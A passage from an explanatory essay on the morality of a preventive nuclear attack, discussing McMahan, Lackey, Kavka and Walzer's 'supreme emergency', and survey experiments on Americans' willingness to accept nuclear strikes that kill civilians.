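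Many advocates of attacking the Soviet Union could not have used this defence anyway. If they hoped that the shock of losing its cities would make the Soviet government surrender, the deaths were part of how the attack was supposed to work. The planners of 1947 who saw civilian suffering as a bonus did not treat it as a regrettable side effect either.

Aiming carefully might not save many people, because fallout drifts and many targets lie near cities. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin quote a September 1961 briefing to President Kennedy, which concluded that "limiting attacks to military targets has little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure."

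So an attack that passes the test of discrimination must still be proportionate, and that takes more than causing fewer expected deaths than waiting would. The break-even calculation treats killing a person as no worse than failing to prevent a death. McMahan thinks killing is worse, so an attack must save more people than it kills, and many more if the killing is intentional. He gives no ratio. The table shows how likely the later war has to be under different ratios, using the invented attack that kills 10 million people to prevent a war that would kill 100 million.

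| Deaths the attack must prevent for each person it kills | Required chance of war if the attack is certain to work | Required chance of war if the attack has an 80% chance of working and failure brings war at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | Impossible |

Someone who thinks killing is only somewhat worse than letting die can therefore still accept the attack if the forecast of war is very reliable. But with a ratio of five to one, justifying an attack that might fail requires confidence that good forecasters hardly ever have about events years away.

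### Lackey's change of ground

A new estimate can reverse an objection based on expected deaths. Lackey's 1982 argument against deterrence had this weakness because it depended on a ratio of fifteen to one. If someone had convinced him that deterrence made nuclear war twenty times less likely, the same argument would have supported keeping the weapons.

*Immoral Risks* (Lackey, 1985) criticizes nuclear deterrence on deontological grounds. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. As the title suggests, Lackey objects to the risk itself, which deterrence imposes on millions of people even if nobody ever fires a missile.

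Lackey objects to deterrence because it puts innocent people at risk of nuclear death. Killing them must be worse, so anyone who accepts this objection has an even stronger reason to reject a preventive attack. But the objection is also a problem for people who oppose an attack and favour deterrence, because a state that relies on deterrence usually has to intend to retaliate, and retaliation would kill millions of innocent people.

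The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. His example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Lackey had objected that it would be wrong to intend to spit on any member of some minority whom one met, even if such a meeting was unlikely. Kavka replies that this intention protects nobody, while the intention to retaliate is very likely to prevent a terrible crime. McMahan also denies that the intention behind deterrence is enough to make it wrong.

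Someone can accept a threat to destroy Moscow while holding that it would be wrong to destroy it, though many people find this paradoxical. A threat that succeeds kills nobody, but a preventive attack kills millions even when it succeeds.

### When enough is at stake

An absolute prohibition on killing innocent people would forbid killing one person even if that were the only way to stop a war that would kill five billion, and few people would accept that. Kavka cites Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel, Richard Brandt and Michael Walzer as philosophers who treat some prohibitions as absolute but acknowledge that catastrophes might require exceptions. An advocate of preventive attack can therefore accept nearly everything McMahan says about liability, including that the people in the cities are innocent and that the attack would wrong them, and still argue that it should go ahead because the later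 war would be much worse.

Kavka gives conditions for when results should decide in this way. A great deal must be at stake. Either the best act has far better expected results than the alternatives, or nobody can calculate expected results reliably and the possible outcomes differ enormously. He then adds three restrictions:

- the aim must be to prevent great harm, not to gain benefits;
- people must be likely to suffer serious injustices if the agent does not do the most useful act;
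- the act must involve, at most, a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

A preventive attack would aim to prevent great harm, but serious injustices would be likely without it only if the later war was likely. A 15% chance of war would not be enough, even if it was above the break-even point. An attack that deliberately killed the people in a city would also be certain to involve an inherent evil. Deterrence can meet the restriction that such an evil be only slightly likely, because it probably never leads to the killing it threatens.

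Kavka added the restriction about inherent evil so that people who believe in absolute prohibitions could accept his principle. An advocate of attack who has no such beliefs could drop the restriction. That would leave only the principle that results decide when a great deal is at stake, and the advocate would still need to know which act had the best results.

### Supreme emergency

The best-known conditions for striking first are in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer rejects any attack that is merely preventive, because the soldiers it kills are doing nothing threatening. He allows a state to strike first only when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy clearly intends to do harm and is actively preparing to do it, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger.

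Walzer thinks Israel met these conditions in 1967. Egypt had expelled the United Nations force from the Sinai, moved its army there, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and announced that its goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the war, but he thinks Israel could not safely live under that threat. The Soviet Union in 1948 was hostile and building a bomb, and waiting arguably made it more dangerous. But Walzer does not count boasts or an ordinary arms race as a sufficient threat.

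Those conditions apply to starting a war against an enemy's armed forces. Walzer thinks deliberately killing civilians can be justified only in what Winston Churchill called a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and catastrophic. His example is Britain early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombers were almost the only way to hit Germany. He thinks the bombing of German cities could be defended then, but not later, when there were other ways to win and most of the bombing took place. He also does not think the United States faced a supreme emergency when it bombed Hiroshima.

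A predicted nuclear war would be catastrophic enough, but it would not be imminent. An advocate of a preventive attack could reply, as Dipert and McMahan do, that imminence matters mainly as a sign that the evidence of a threat is good.

But imminence also shows that the other options have run out. A government that expects a war in ten years has ten years to build safer forces, negotiate, or wait for the enemy's leader to die. Stalin died less than five years after Russell spoke at Westminster School. An advocate who claims that a predicted war is a supreme emergency would have to know that none of these options could work.

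Walzer himself relaxed the demand for imminence in the case of nuclear weapons. He thought they had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and he reluctantly accepted deterrence for that reason. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes his explanation, "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it". This gives little support to an advocate who says that a permanent emergency would justify an attack too, because Walzer defended the threat on the grounds that carrying it out would be so terrible.

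In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises the possibility that the exception might also be available to the other side. In 1948 the Soviet government faced the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, whose planners were drawing up surprise attacks. If a feared war could count as a supreme emergency, Stalin could have claimed one as easily as Truman.

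Some philosophers think even Walzer's exception is too permissive. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, would allow attacks on civilians only to prevent something like the extermination of a whole people. A large enough nuclear war might qualify, but an advocate of a preventive attack would still have to show that the war was coming and that nothing else could stop it.

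In a 2006 preface, Walzer considers a utilitarian argument for the invasion of Iraq, that a short war might have been better than continuing to contain Saddam Hussein, which was costly and risky. He replies that this argument works only if one is optimistic about how much harm the war will do, and that nobody is morally entitled to such optimism when other people bear the risk. On this view, a government could still attack if even a pessimistic estimate favored it, but Russell's hope of a short war would not have justified one.

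### What people say they would accept

Philosophers' judgments about such cases may be unusual, and several surveys have asked ordinary Americans about similar trade-offs. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945, but in an imaginary war with Iran. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could either march on Tehran, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb.

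Of the respondents, 56% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground war. According to the two researchers' later summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 67% preferred an attack with ordinary bombs that would kill as many. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half still preferred the nuclear attack when it would kill two million. In another version, respondents could choose a settlement that left Iran's supreme leader without political power but did not prosecute him. About as many chose this as chose a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000.

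Many supporters of the bomb seem to have thought that its victims were liable. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that a large majority of these supporters held the Iranian people partly responsible for not overthrowing their government. By that reasoning, the children of Tehran would be partly responsible too.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who reran part of the study, disputed its pessimistic interpretation in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians Nope* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019). She and Alexander Montgomery later found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

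*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which Slovic and his colleagues varied the numbers in the same story. Their online sample was 2,957 Americans, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose between continuing a ground war that the United States was expected to win and ending it with a nuclear strike. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill two million.

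| American soldiers expected to die in the ground war | Support for the strike that kills 100,000 | Support for the strike that kills two million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support for the strike rose fairly steadily with the number of American soldiers it would save, but more than a fifth of participants chose it even when it would save only 100. When expected American losses were below 8,000, support differed little whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or two million.

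The researchers then told everyone that the military had found two possible targets in the city, one where a bomb would kill 100,000 people and one where it would kill two million. Participants could choose either target or continue the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the deadlier strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, and nearly all of it was now for the smaller strike. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%.

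Both groups ended up with the same three options, but the group that had started with the deadlier strike was eight points more willing to use a nuclear weapon. The ground war and the smaller strike had not changed, and the deadlier strike had only made the smaller one look better.

### Whether the surveys count against the argument

In all the Iran scenarios, Iran has already attacked and the bomb is meant to end the war, so the strike is not preventive. It also would not save lives overall unless the ground war killed a great many Iranians, whose deaths were left out of the story. Most participants in the 2024 experiments chose the ground war, though many gave reasons other than the number of deaths, such as that killing civilians is wrong.

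The Japan Times (2019) reported a survey in which over a third of Americans would support a preventive attack on North Korea, even a nuclear one that would kill about a million people. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) objected that the survey told people little about deterrence or diplomacy, so some of them may have assumed that war was inevitable. One supporter of the strike put the chance of North Korean retaliation at 10% with the strike and 100% without it. That person accepted the lives-saved argument by leaving out the possibility of peace, much as Russell did at Westminster School.

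The 2024 experiments suggest a reason to distrust the argument's appeal. The argument relies on comparing a terrible attack with something worse, and such a comparison can make an attack look acceptable even when it should make no difference. Nobody in the experiments had to choose the deadlier strike, so having it as an option was no reason to prefer the smaller one.

But an argument can be correct even if a bias makes it attractive. If the later war is really coming, an honest advocate has to mention it, because it is what will happen if the state does not attack. How far the experiments count against the argument therefore depends on how likely the later war is. If the chance is 90%, the comparison is mostly fair, but if it is 2%, the later war acts as a decoy, much like the deadlier strike in the experiment.

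The argument may also lose some of its appeal because of "psychic numbing", which Slovic and Lin describe as the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Ten million deaths and a hundred million may both feel enormous, so people may hardly feel the difference that the argument depends on. Numbing also makes people feel less for the victims of the attack itself. In 1981 Roger Fisher, an expert on negotiation, proposed implanting the nuclear launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill the volunteer to get it before killing millions. Some people objected that this would distort the president's judgment.

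McMahan's account of liability does not depend on how vividly anyone imagines the victims. The people in the target cities have done nothing to lose their protection from being killed, whether the president sees one of them or none. This is a reply to an advocate who also dismisses the objection to killing innocent people as a feeling that only works at close range. Unlike Fisher's volunteer, the people in the cities have not agreed to the risk.
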